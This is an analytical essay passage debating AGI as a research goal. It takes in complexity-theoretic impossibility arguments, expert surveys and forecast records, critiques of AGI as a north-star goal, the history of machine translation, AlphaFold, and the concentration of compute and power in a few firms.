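Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that are humanlike in situation s, and n measures the size of the situation. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the chance of picking a humanlike behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) only has to be at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. With n = 100 and d = 2, for example, the program only has to beat random guessing by one in 10,000. Ingenia's method only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program. These low requirements make the theorem stronger, because if meeting them is intractable, so is building anything that deserves the name AGI.

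The "Ingenia Theorem" is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. Its proof depends on a version of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe the conjecture, which means that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly. Because learning from samples involves chance, the proof needs the slightly stronger assumption that even methods that make random choices and occasionally make mistakes can't solve all of NP quickly. *The Status of the P versus NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2009) explains that learning would be easy if P equalled NP, because a computer could quickly find the shortest program that fits the data.

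The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of samples, each made up of a string of bits x and a single bit y. The samples are guaranteed to fit one of two cases, and the task is to find out which. Either some efficient program of length at most k always predicts y from x, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this kind of problem is NP-hard, meaning that a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP.

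Suppose that Ingenia had a machine that solved AI-by-Learning quickly. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each string x as a situation and each bit y as a behaviour. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so guessing succeeds half the time.
2. Run the machine on the samples and ask for a program of length at most k.
3. Test that program on fresh samples. If it beats guessing by one percentage point, 40,000 samples are enough to tell 51% from 50%.
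4. Repeat this a reasonable number of times. If a perfect program exists, the machine will sooner or later return one that passes the test. If no short program beats a coin toss, nothing it returns can pass, except by a fluke.

The test results would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. If that is impossible, so is Ingenia's machine.

### Whether the refuted hypothesis matters

In October 2026, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the puzzle with switches and rules, grows exponentially with n. 3-SAT is also in NP, but the refutation does not affect the theorem, because P ≠ NP requires only that this time grow faster than every fixed power of n.

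The new algorithm is far too slow to threaten P ≠ NP. Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives its running time as roughly 2 to the power of n·log log n / √(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. With base-2 logarithms and the constant left out, that exponent is three quarters of n when n is 2⁶⁴, and half of n when n is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, including any that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow adds that the algorithm offers nothing new for some other well-known problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route for a travelling salesman.

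People often explain intractability by saying that the amount of computation needed grows exponentially. NP-hardness alone never implied exponential growth, and the refutation does leave less support for the claim that the computation needed for learning must grow that fast.

### Arbitrary data and human data

The best-known reply is *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* by Michael Guerzhoy (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Guerzhoy argues that the description of the problem uses D to mean the distribution of human situations and behaviours, while the proof uses it to mean any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. The proof shows that no quick learner succeeds on all of those distributions, but a learner of human behaviour only has to succeed on one.

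Guerzhoy points out that if the proof were sound, it would still hold with "AGI" replaced by "recognising the images in ImageNet". It would then prove that nobody can train a program to classify those photographs, though engineers did so in 2012. One could even use it to "prove" that a machine can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

The theorem does not rule these out because it concerns the worst case, and a problem can be hard in general while many instances of it are easy. For example, if every rule in the switch puzzle names two switches instead of three, a computer can solve it quickly. Human behaviour might also be an easy instance, because it is highly structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and natural images have a hierarchical structure that suits certain network designs. A learner whose design matches the structure can succeed where a blind search would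 take too long.

Van Rooij and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that D isn't completely arbitrary, because an efficient process must be able to generate the samples, as presumably holds for human behaviour. Guerzhoy considers this restriction much too weak, because it still allows strings of gibberish that no person would write, or the output of a cryptographic hash function, which a computer can produce in an instant but which looks random to any learner. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that real engineers face a problem at least as hard as Ingenia's, since she has ideal conditions. Her free samples do make her task easier, but having to cope with every efficient distribution makes it harder, so the theorem doesn't give a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task.

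A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as a hash function, since people can carry out algorithms that scramble information. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and mostly carry out such algorithms with pen and paper. If the data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. Without them, the problem may be impossible but also uninteresting. For example, no machine could predict the message a person produces with a secret random key, and nobody would refuse to call a machine AGI for that reason.

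Guerzhoy's main objection seems right, and the success of language models strengthens it. They predict human text far better than random guessing, the kind of thing the theorem was meant to rule out. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that no finite system can contradict the theorem, because it describes how the computing resources needed grow as situations get larger without limit. But for the same reason, it doesn't give the resources needed for situations of any particular size, and people only ever deal with situations of limited size. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Whether human abilities have enough of the right structure for a machine to learn them is an empirical question that no result in complexity theory has settled.

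### What researchers believe

Surveys can't settle that question, but they show how far the people who build these systems share the critics' doubts. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed natural language processing researchers in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. They reported answers from 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Americans were overrepresented, and many respondents came to the survey through Twitter.

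The statement about understanding, on which respondents split almost evenly, concerned what "some generative model trained only on text" could do given enough data and computing power, so someone could agree with it and still think that no model of 2022 understood anything. Agreement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe, which suggests that the answers depended partly on local intellectual habits.

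Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language processing, given the resources that could exist this century. Respondents had expected 47% of their colleagues to agree, the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual opinion. But 57% thought that recent large models were significant steps toward AGI, and 58% thought that understanding AGI's potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field. The survey deliberately left AGI undefined. Many researchers apparently saw scaling as real progress toward AGI but not as sufficient for every problem.

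The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scientific society, found similar doubts when it surveyed 475 people for a panel report in March 2025. About three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It is hard to say whether later events have proved them wrong, because "current approaches" is vague. Training on tasks with checkable answers was already in use but has grown enormously since, and people may disagree about whether that counts as scaling or as a new method.

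In the same survey, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. This result concerns whether AGI is worth pursuing, not whether it is possible, and is probably the best evidence that Bender's doubts about the goal have support well beyond linguistics. But the question was somewhat lopsided, since few people would oppose keeping risks acceptable, and someone at an AI company might say they want to build AGI with acceptable risks.

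Researchers' forecasts for AGI depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave unaided machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. The two questions seem nearly equivalent, yet the answers are 69 years apart. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one given in the previous year's survey. Opinions that change this much with the wording, or within a year, are weak evidence about whether AGI is feasible.

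A newer project surveys the same experts repeatedly. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gives a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The average expert gives a 28% chance of slow progress, in which AI is only a useful assistant. A commenter who checked the full report disputed these figures. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, conclude that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company heads' claims that superintelligence is imminent.

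*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026 more than half of the AI researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This is a judgement about danger, but people who expected the research to fail would have little reason to want it slowed, so the result fits better with a fear that the companies will succeed.

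### The record of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked some of these expectations by comparing 18 months of forecasts with the results. He has argued since early 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility, and he included his own predictions, most of which were on track or too low. The general public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious.

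| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
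| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. The expert panel had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than a year after the forecast was published. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and those that need a new idea.

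He blames two mistakes for his early forecasts. He only half believed that the faster progress of 2024 would last, and he did not appreciate that on this kind of steady curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Models can therefore score very low on a benchmark a year or two before they master it.

Some well-known predictions were too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described an exceptionally fast route to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. That is slower than the scenario but much faster than most experts expected. Revenue exceeded the scenario's forecast, which put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion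 in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less flattering record. By September it had settled five prominent predictions, and only one, a gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site looks for the loudest predictions, which are likely to be exaggerated, and it counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18.

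### What the record shows about the final goal

If AI researchers expected a famous open problem to take until about 2054 and it took less than two years, their opinion that AGI is unlikely should count for less. Fast progress is also some evidence that human behaviour in general has the structure that makes learning possible, which the intractability theorem leaves open. This evidence gets stronger as machines learn a wider range of human abilities from data and feedback.

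But the six forecasts in Todd's table depend on one another. FrontierMath scores, programming scores and the length of tasks all rose because the same models improved, so anyone who expected the faster trend to continue would have been right about all of them at once. That record shows a good understanding of one 18-month period. A forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about what happens after scores reach 100%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises a similar problem about AI programs that now forecast as well as the best people. These programs have done well on traditional questions, but researchers still have to find out how quickly their accuracy falls on other kinds.

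Forecasts of AGI itself have a much worse history. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Both men knew the field as well as anyone, but they had seen real progress on particular problems and assumed that the rest would follow at the same speed. Today's forecasters have far more data about trends, but they could still make this mistake, because no trend line shows the point at which AGI would be reached.

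Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there has been none. This bears directly on OpenAI's definition of AGI, because a machine that outperforms people at most economically valuable work would be hard to miss in those figures if it were already in wide use. The lack of an effect doesn't show that such a machine is impossible, since companies may need years to reorganise around a new technology. It does mean that the surprising results so far come mostly from tests, mathematics and sales, and that a forecaster who was right about all three has not yet been tested on most of the work people do.

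## What a single overarching goal does to a research field

A goal can be within reach and still be a poor one for a whole field to organise itself around. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, makes that case against AGI. A north-star goal is a single distant aim that sets the direction of a whole field. The paper describes six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes all six worse. It doesn't claim that AGI created the traps, which leaves open how much dropping AGI as a goal would help with each one.

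### Six traps

People fall into the "illusion of consensus" when they use the same word and wrongly assume they share a goal. The paper's example is news reports and company marketing that refer to AGI as if everyone knew what it was. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to a word hiding disagreement, not to disagreement itself. People have never settled what privacy is, and this has helped the idea adapt to new technology. Much of this trap can be blamed on the term "AGI", since the trap is largely about the word, but by late 2026 few people can still have been under the illusion. Mitchell told Hendrix in March 2025 that organisations would soon declare AGI achieved because so much money had gone into it. When OpenAI's president did roughly that 18 months later, much of the coverage was about what he meant.

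"Supercharging bad science" covers vague concepts and careless experiments. In one of the paper's examples, researchers built a model that could link objects in a picture to their wider visual context, and presented this as evidence of "imagination". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also complain that machine-learning researchers often explore without a hypothesis and then write as if they had tested one. A researcher might try twenty versions of a method, find one that beats the previous best score, and report that she had expected that version to win. Blili-Hamelin conceded to Hendrix that every problem in this part of the paper exists independently of AGI, though he thinks the vagueness of the term makes them much worse. The paper doesn't show this, because it doesn't compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't. Psychologists and medical researchers have had the same trouble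 with exploratory findings without trying to build AGI.

The example of "presuming value-neutrality" is Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence. Someone had to decide that this technical-looking formula should count success in simple environments for more than success in complicated ones, and a person who cared mostly about nursing or teaching would have chosen other weights. Psychologists had similar arguments about human intelligence long before anyone used the term AGI, and some proposed purely statistical definitions because cultures disagree about what intelligence is. This trap seems to come with the word "intelligence", so dropping "general" would not remove it.

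Researchers lose the "goal lottery" when they adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its merits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that this applies to OpenAI's economic definition of AGI and to the race for top benchmark scores. They are sceptical even of the ARC puzzles, which they expect to become another score to chase. Their historical example is neural networks, which were neglected for decades while industry invested in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. Neural networks revived partly because suitable chips had become widely available. This history shows that luck and incentives were shaping research goals before AGI became a popular one, and that the neglected researchers were working on the methods behind today's language models. Critics should therefore be a little cautious about declaring that a goal has no merit.

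"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. Developers incur it when they call a system general instead of deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system can do to whether its performance surprises people. Mitchell told Hendrix that developers train models on newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction about the band NSYNC and pictures of cats, and call the mixture general without looking closely at what is in it. They then can't predict very well how the model will behave. The goal of AGI probably contributes to this problem, because a company that only wanted to translate contracts would have had to think about which texts to use. But wanting to sell one product to everybody has a similar effect. Putting off the decision about what a model is for can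 also be sensible, and developers who did so found many uses for their model afterwards.

"Normalized exclusion" means leaving communities and whole disciplines out of decisions about goals. The paper's example is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, a failure first reported in 2015 that was still occurring more than eight years later. This software was narrow, so the pursuit of AGI can't have caused the failure. Mitchell makes a better case for AGI's influence by arguing that people who think their system already covers medicine see less need to consult doctors. Companies now pay professionals to grade their models' work, but that is a much smaller role than helping to choose the goal. The cost of computing power also excludes most universities from the largest projects, and the pursuit of AGI plausibly makes this worse because its leading supporters rely on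 scale.

### Specificity, pluralism and inclusion

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their scientific, engineering and social goals very specifically, that the field pursue many goals by many routes, and that more disciplines and affected communities help choose those goals. Pursuing many goals would mean, for example, dividing computing power more evenly among projects instead of devoting most of it to AGI. They accept that a single shared goal is sometimes necessary, as it may be for climate change, but they don't think a research field should assume so from the start.

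They also consider the reply that researchers could keep AGI as the goal and define it better. They credit Morris and colleagues, who proposed the grid of AGI levels, with avoiding some of the traps, and don't rule out that others could do the same. But they answer that people want AGI as a goal mainly because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with pluralism, and that the terms "intelligence" and "generality" will encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them.

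If the field must have an overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is an odd choice for people who want specific goals, because it is even vaguer than AGI and every AI company would endorse it. It makes more sense as a test for each project than as a goal for the whole field. Researchers can test whether a tool helps patients, and Mitchell, who once worked on assistive technology, wants policymakers to ask what a technology will be used for and what evidence would show that it works for that use.

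### The box in the pen

An older dispute shows what can happen when a field does have a specific goal. In the 1950s, many machine translation researchers aimed for fully automatic translation as good as an experienced translator's. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, helped found the field, and by his own account he was probably the only person in the world working on it more than half-time in June 1952. By the end of 1958, the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers and cost about three million dollars a year. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that its main goal was unreasonable.

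Bar-Hillel's best-known example is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). A boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and many languages use different words for the two. Readers immediately choose the playpen because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, because the sizes aren't given in the surrounding words.

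His colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought that this would require a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People work out such facts when needed, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do so in the right circumstances. He concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" could find the right meaning of "pen" in the story.

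He recommended that a machine produce a draft and a human "post-editor" finish it. The machine should offer several translations of a doubtful word instead of picking the most common one, because readers of a smooth translation would have no warning when it was wrong. He thought it equally reasonable to pursue full automation for theoretical insight, so long as nobody confused that work with building a practical tool.

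The specific goal didn't prevent bad science. One group at Georgetown University claimed that high-quality automatic translation of Russian chemistry papers was close. According to Bar-Hillel, the group demonstrated its program mostly on texts that its staff had prepared, the output was far worse on a text they had only partly prepared, and the group kept the details of its method secret. But because the goal was clear, he could say exactly how to check the claim: let outsiders choose a varied set of texts and compare the results with a qualified translator's. Nobody can say as exactly how to check a claim to have built AGI without first settling on a definition.

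### The ALPAC report

In 1964 three American agencies that had paid for the research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess it. Anthony Oettinger, a committee member, had already written that he broadly agreed with Bar-Hillel's critique (Oettinger, 1963). The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), led the United States to cut back its support for the field. Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC* that the committee considered only the government's need for translations from Russian, and found no shortage of translators. One service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. ALPAC saw no prospect of useful machine translation and recommended better aids for human translators.

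It was almost as critical of Bar-Hillel's alternative, in which people edit the machine's output. An Air Force unit that worked this way took 109 days to deliver a document, while outside contractors took at least 65. In a small study of translators, eight found post-editing harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier, and six found it about the same.

Substantial American funding stopped for some twenty years, and Hutchins recalls that an interest in machine translation became "almost shameful". He also thinks people exaggerate the report's effect, since several projects had ended before it appeared and others continued into the 1970s. The episode is still a good argument for pluralism, because most of the money for language processing went to full-scale machine translation, and a negative verdict on that one goal endangered the whole field. The committee's chairman, John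 Pierce, added a statement asking the government to keep supporting computational linguistics. He warned that small experiments had been misleading and that researchers could tackle the real problems only with grammars, dictionaries and texts above a certain size. If AGI came to look hopeless, or if investors merely lost patience, useful research that now depends on AGI money could suffer in the same way.

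### Translation today

Two years after his survey, Bar-Hillel went further and wrote that some researchers, himself included, were now quite certain that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts (Bar-Hillel, 1962). That prediction was wrong. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reexamined evaluations by WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, in which annotators marked errors in both human and machine translations. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of the three tested in 2024. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the human segments contained at least one error. A second analysis, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), found that machines had overtaken the human translation in accuracy while the human one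 was still clearly more fluent, whereas Bar-Hillel had worried about machines that were fluent but inaccurate.

Current language models can handle the box and the pen without anyone having written them a universal encyclopedia. They learned enough about boxes and playpens from an enormous amount of text, so Weaver was closer to the truth than Bar-Hillel, although the useful words were mostly in other documents rather than in the story about John. Bar-Hillel had dismissed much of the interest in statistics as a waste of time, but in the same survey he correctly wrote that only machines able to learn, in a sophisticated sense, could consistently produce good translations. He was wrong to treat an obstacle for hand-written programs as an obstacle for every imaginable program.

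Sentences like his are still hard to translate automatically. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples that leading systems fail to translate correctly, each with rules for what a good translation must get right. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Czech has different words for male and female nurses, and Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the female one. The best system passed only about 40% of the hardest text examples. We can infer little from this about ordinary texts, because an example was included only if at least eight of ten automatic translations failed. The results also don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable.

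Zouhar and colleagues also found good evidence for Bar-Hillel's warning about smooth mistakes. They asked people fluent in both languages to score some of the translations out of 100. Human translations got 81 and Gemini's got 77. When the same people saw the rules, which told them what to look for, they gave the human translations 91 and Gemini's 68. Similarly, the models could mostly produce a good translation but didn't notice what was difficult about the text. Their average pass rate rose from 7% to 90% when they were given the rules before translating, but only to 13% when they had to write their own.

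Post-editing, the partnership between people and machines that Bar-Hillel recommended, has also done better than ALPAC expected. For its 2026 evaluation of automatic quality scores, WMT said that any reference translations, which serve as a standard for judging machine translation, would be machine output that people had post-edited or that had been selected and reviewed automatically.

### What translation can show about AGI

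The history of machine translation shows the risk of concluding that a problem will never be solved because nobody yet knows how to solve it. Bar-Hillel knew the field as well as anyone, and his example showed a real difficulty, but he couldn't foresee a method that depended on computers and collections of text that didn't yet exist. Critics who list what language models can't do are in much the same position.

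Machine translation's success doesn't imply that AGI will work out too. People remember machine translation partly because it eventually succeeded, and goals that never did would support the opposite conclusion. Translation also had human translators as a standard, which let researchers see how far they had to go. And Bar-Hillel's practical advice was good for decades, because a goal that is reachable in principle can still be a bad basis for this year's budget. An agency that needed Russian chemistry papers in 1960 would have been foolish to wait for full automation.

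Neither side can take full credit for the Transformer. It is the most important general method, and it came out of research with a specific goal, translation. But that happened only because people kept trying to automate translation instead of settling for better dictionaries.

### AlphaFold and the general models

AlphaFold is the strongest example of what AI can do with a narrow goal. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for about fifty years to predict the shape from the chain. AlphaFold compares a protein with related ones in other species. Positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are probably close to each other in the folded protein. The network combines these clues with what it learned from well over 100,000 known structures, then predicts the positions of the atoms and estimates how reliable each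 part of the prediction is. In 2020 it did far better than the other entries in a blind contest, where the organisers compared predictions with structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published.

AlphaFold is almost exactly the kind of project Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for. Its goal was specific, outsiders could check the result, and another discipline had supplied the data and the contest that tested it. But DeepMind, which built it, was founded to build AGI. A north-star goal evidently doesn't have to crowd out specific ones, at least in a company rich enough to pursue both.

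Purpose-built systems don't always win, either. Zouhar and colleagues tested general models and dedicated translation systems on 911 of their hardest text examples, with these results when the model Gemma 4 checked the rules:

| System | Built for | Examples passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General use | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General use | 34.5% |
| Gemma 4 | General use | 12.0% |
| TranslateGemma | Translation | 8.6% |
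| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General use | 3.4% |
| Google Translate | Translation | 2.9% |
| NLLB 3.3B | Translation | 2.1% |

Size probably explains part of the gap, since Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general model, did hardly better than Google Translate. But hard translation often depends on knowledge of sport, slang or toy boxes, so broad training gives a system an advantage. General models have also overtaken specialised systems in mathematics. Predicting a protein's shape is different because the input and output always have the same form and there is a large, clean set of examples to learn from. For tasks like that, a purpose-built network is likely to stay cheaper and easier to test. A general model can also use such a network as a tool, so a laboratory can have both.

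Bender and her allies often recommend purpose-built tools, and AlphaFold shows how well such tools can work. The translation results count against the stronger claim that useful tools must be built for one purpose. Even assistive technology, Mitchell's example of a better goal, now relies on general models. In 2023 the app Be My Eyes began using GPT-4 to describe photographs to blind people.

### Other targets

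Some people object to AGI as a slogan but not to general methods. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that the term was imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction, and that he preferred "powerful AI". He described it as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields that can use a computer and work on a task for days or weeks. This description is more specific than most definitions of AGI, which makes it easier to tell whether a company has succeeded. But Anthropic is still trying to build much the same machine, so the new name doesn't reduce exclusion or the concentration of effort. Blili-Hamelin's view is more moderate than the title of his paper suggests. He told Hendrix that he had been surprised by how many accounts of AGI he found thoughtful, and that his main complaint was that people skip over disagreements.

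Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to replace both the goal of AGI and its name. He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us because we can't imagine most of the problems we are bad at, so "general" is the wrong word even for a machine that equals people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system can be good at every possible problem, but Hassabis considers a brain general because it could learn a huge range of things given enough time and data. Hassabis seems right about how people use the word, but LeCun's argument is a reason not to treat the human range of abilities as a natural endpoint.

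In a 2026 paper, LeCun and three colleagues proposed "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, meaning a system that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do and take on useful tasks that people can't. They emphasize how quickly a system can learn a new speciality, which is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence. LeCun also doubts that language models can reach this goal, and he left Meta to start a company that builds systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves and plan by predicting the results of their actions.

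LeCun's proposal would add some variety to the field's methods, which is part of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want. But it is still one overarching goal, and somebody would have to decide which tasks are "important". The surveyed AI researchers who preferred an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to the direct pursuit of AGI would ask both LeCun and OpenAI whether their goals offer that balance.

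## Whether the goal concentrates money and power in a few firms

Bender and her allies think the goal of AGI is partly to blame for keeping most universities out of the largest projects, and that it has given a few companies political influence as well as money. Their argument goes roughly like this:

- Premise 1: Companies pursue AGI mainly by scaling.
- Premise 2: Very few companies can raise the money that scaling takes.
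- Premise 3: Those companies then decide what the field works on, control the data and the models, and win political favours by promising AGI.
- Conclusion: The goal of AGI concentrates money and power in a few firms.

The premises could all be true even if the goal of AGI did not cause the concentration of money and power. If companies would build models just as large to sell ordinary software, giving up on AGI would change very little. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that companies would spend much less without the goal, which is the hardest part to establish.

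### Costs, data and who takes part

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models can be too big. BERT had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and about two years later Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion. They worried about the expense and emissions of training large models, and about who bears them. Emma Strubell and colleagues had estimated in 2019 that one way of automatically designing and training a translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. Gaining a tenth of a point on a standard 100-point translation score this way cost about $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, to suffer environmental harm from English models when nobody was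 building similar ones for their language, Dhivehi.

Bender and colleagues argue that a very large collection of text can still represent rather few people. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In 2016, about two thirds of American Reddit users were men, and nearly as many were between 18 and 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to keep web pages that resembled those in GPT-2's set. The makers of another large data set removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which excluded pornography but probably also many pages by gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues advised researchers to collect only as much text as they could afford to document.

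They also thought the big models were drawing researchers away from other work. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT. This suggests how quickly one company's product became a reference point for the whole field, though a paper can cite a model without working on it.

Google's reaction to the paper is often cited as evidence of corporate control over research. After the company told its employees to take their names off, Mitchell appeared in the published version as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Google said that Gebru had resigned, which she denies, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the paper ignored newer work on efficiency. Google's reaction did not keep the paper from getting attention. MIT Technology Review was already describing it on 4 December 2020, in an article listed on Bender's web page *Stochastic Parrots*.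 The episode shows that a company that builds the largest models may also employ some of the best-informed critics of those models, and can make it hard for these critics to publish. The episode has little to do with AGI, since a company that only wanted to protect its search engine could have done the same.

Dean was partly right about efficiency. In 2021 he, David Patterson and others at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, recalculated the 284 tonnes and got about 3.2, which is 88 times lower. Strubell's team had assumed that the automatic search tried out full-sized models on ordinary hardware, while Google had used small ones in efficient data centres. Google had an obvious interest in a low number, but it also had the records. The correction removes the most striking figure in Bender and colleagues' section on costs, though training later models has emitted far more than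 284 tonnes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, emitted 72,816 tonnes, about 256 times the original, mistaken estimate.

Memphis now offers a more concrete example than the Maldives of who bears the burden. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, describe how xAI powered its Colossus 1 data centre there with on-site gas turbines, which avoided the wait for a grid connection. Residents protested about the pollution, and the dispute went to court. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1.

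In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Yoav Goldberg (2021) endorsed most of the 2021 paper but thought it was wrong to focus on model size. He pointed out that a small model can also learn from bad data and produce racist text, and that Switch-C, the largest model on the paper's list, needs less computation than some smaller ones. He feared that people would conclude that small models were safe. This is a good objection to what the paper says about bias, but it weakens the argument about participation less, because that argument depends on how much the models cost. A reader who replied to him added that large models need several specialised processors just to run, which discourages outsiders from studying them.

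Goldberg also accused the paper of one-sided politics. He thought it assumed that models should reflect the world as its authors would like it to be, and he considered a model of how people actually use language at least as legitimate. A model trained on text without slurs, for instance, can't recognise them as abuse. Some readers answered that the paper only listed risks and did not prescribe how every model should behave. But Goldberg's question about who decides which words are unacceptable is serious, and it matters more when a handful of companies decide for everybody.

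### What companies get from the promise

The 2021 paper is about the size of language models. Hanna and Bender made the connection with AGI four years later in "The Myth of AGI", arguing that the promise of AGI has three practical uses.

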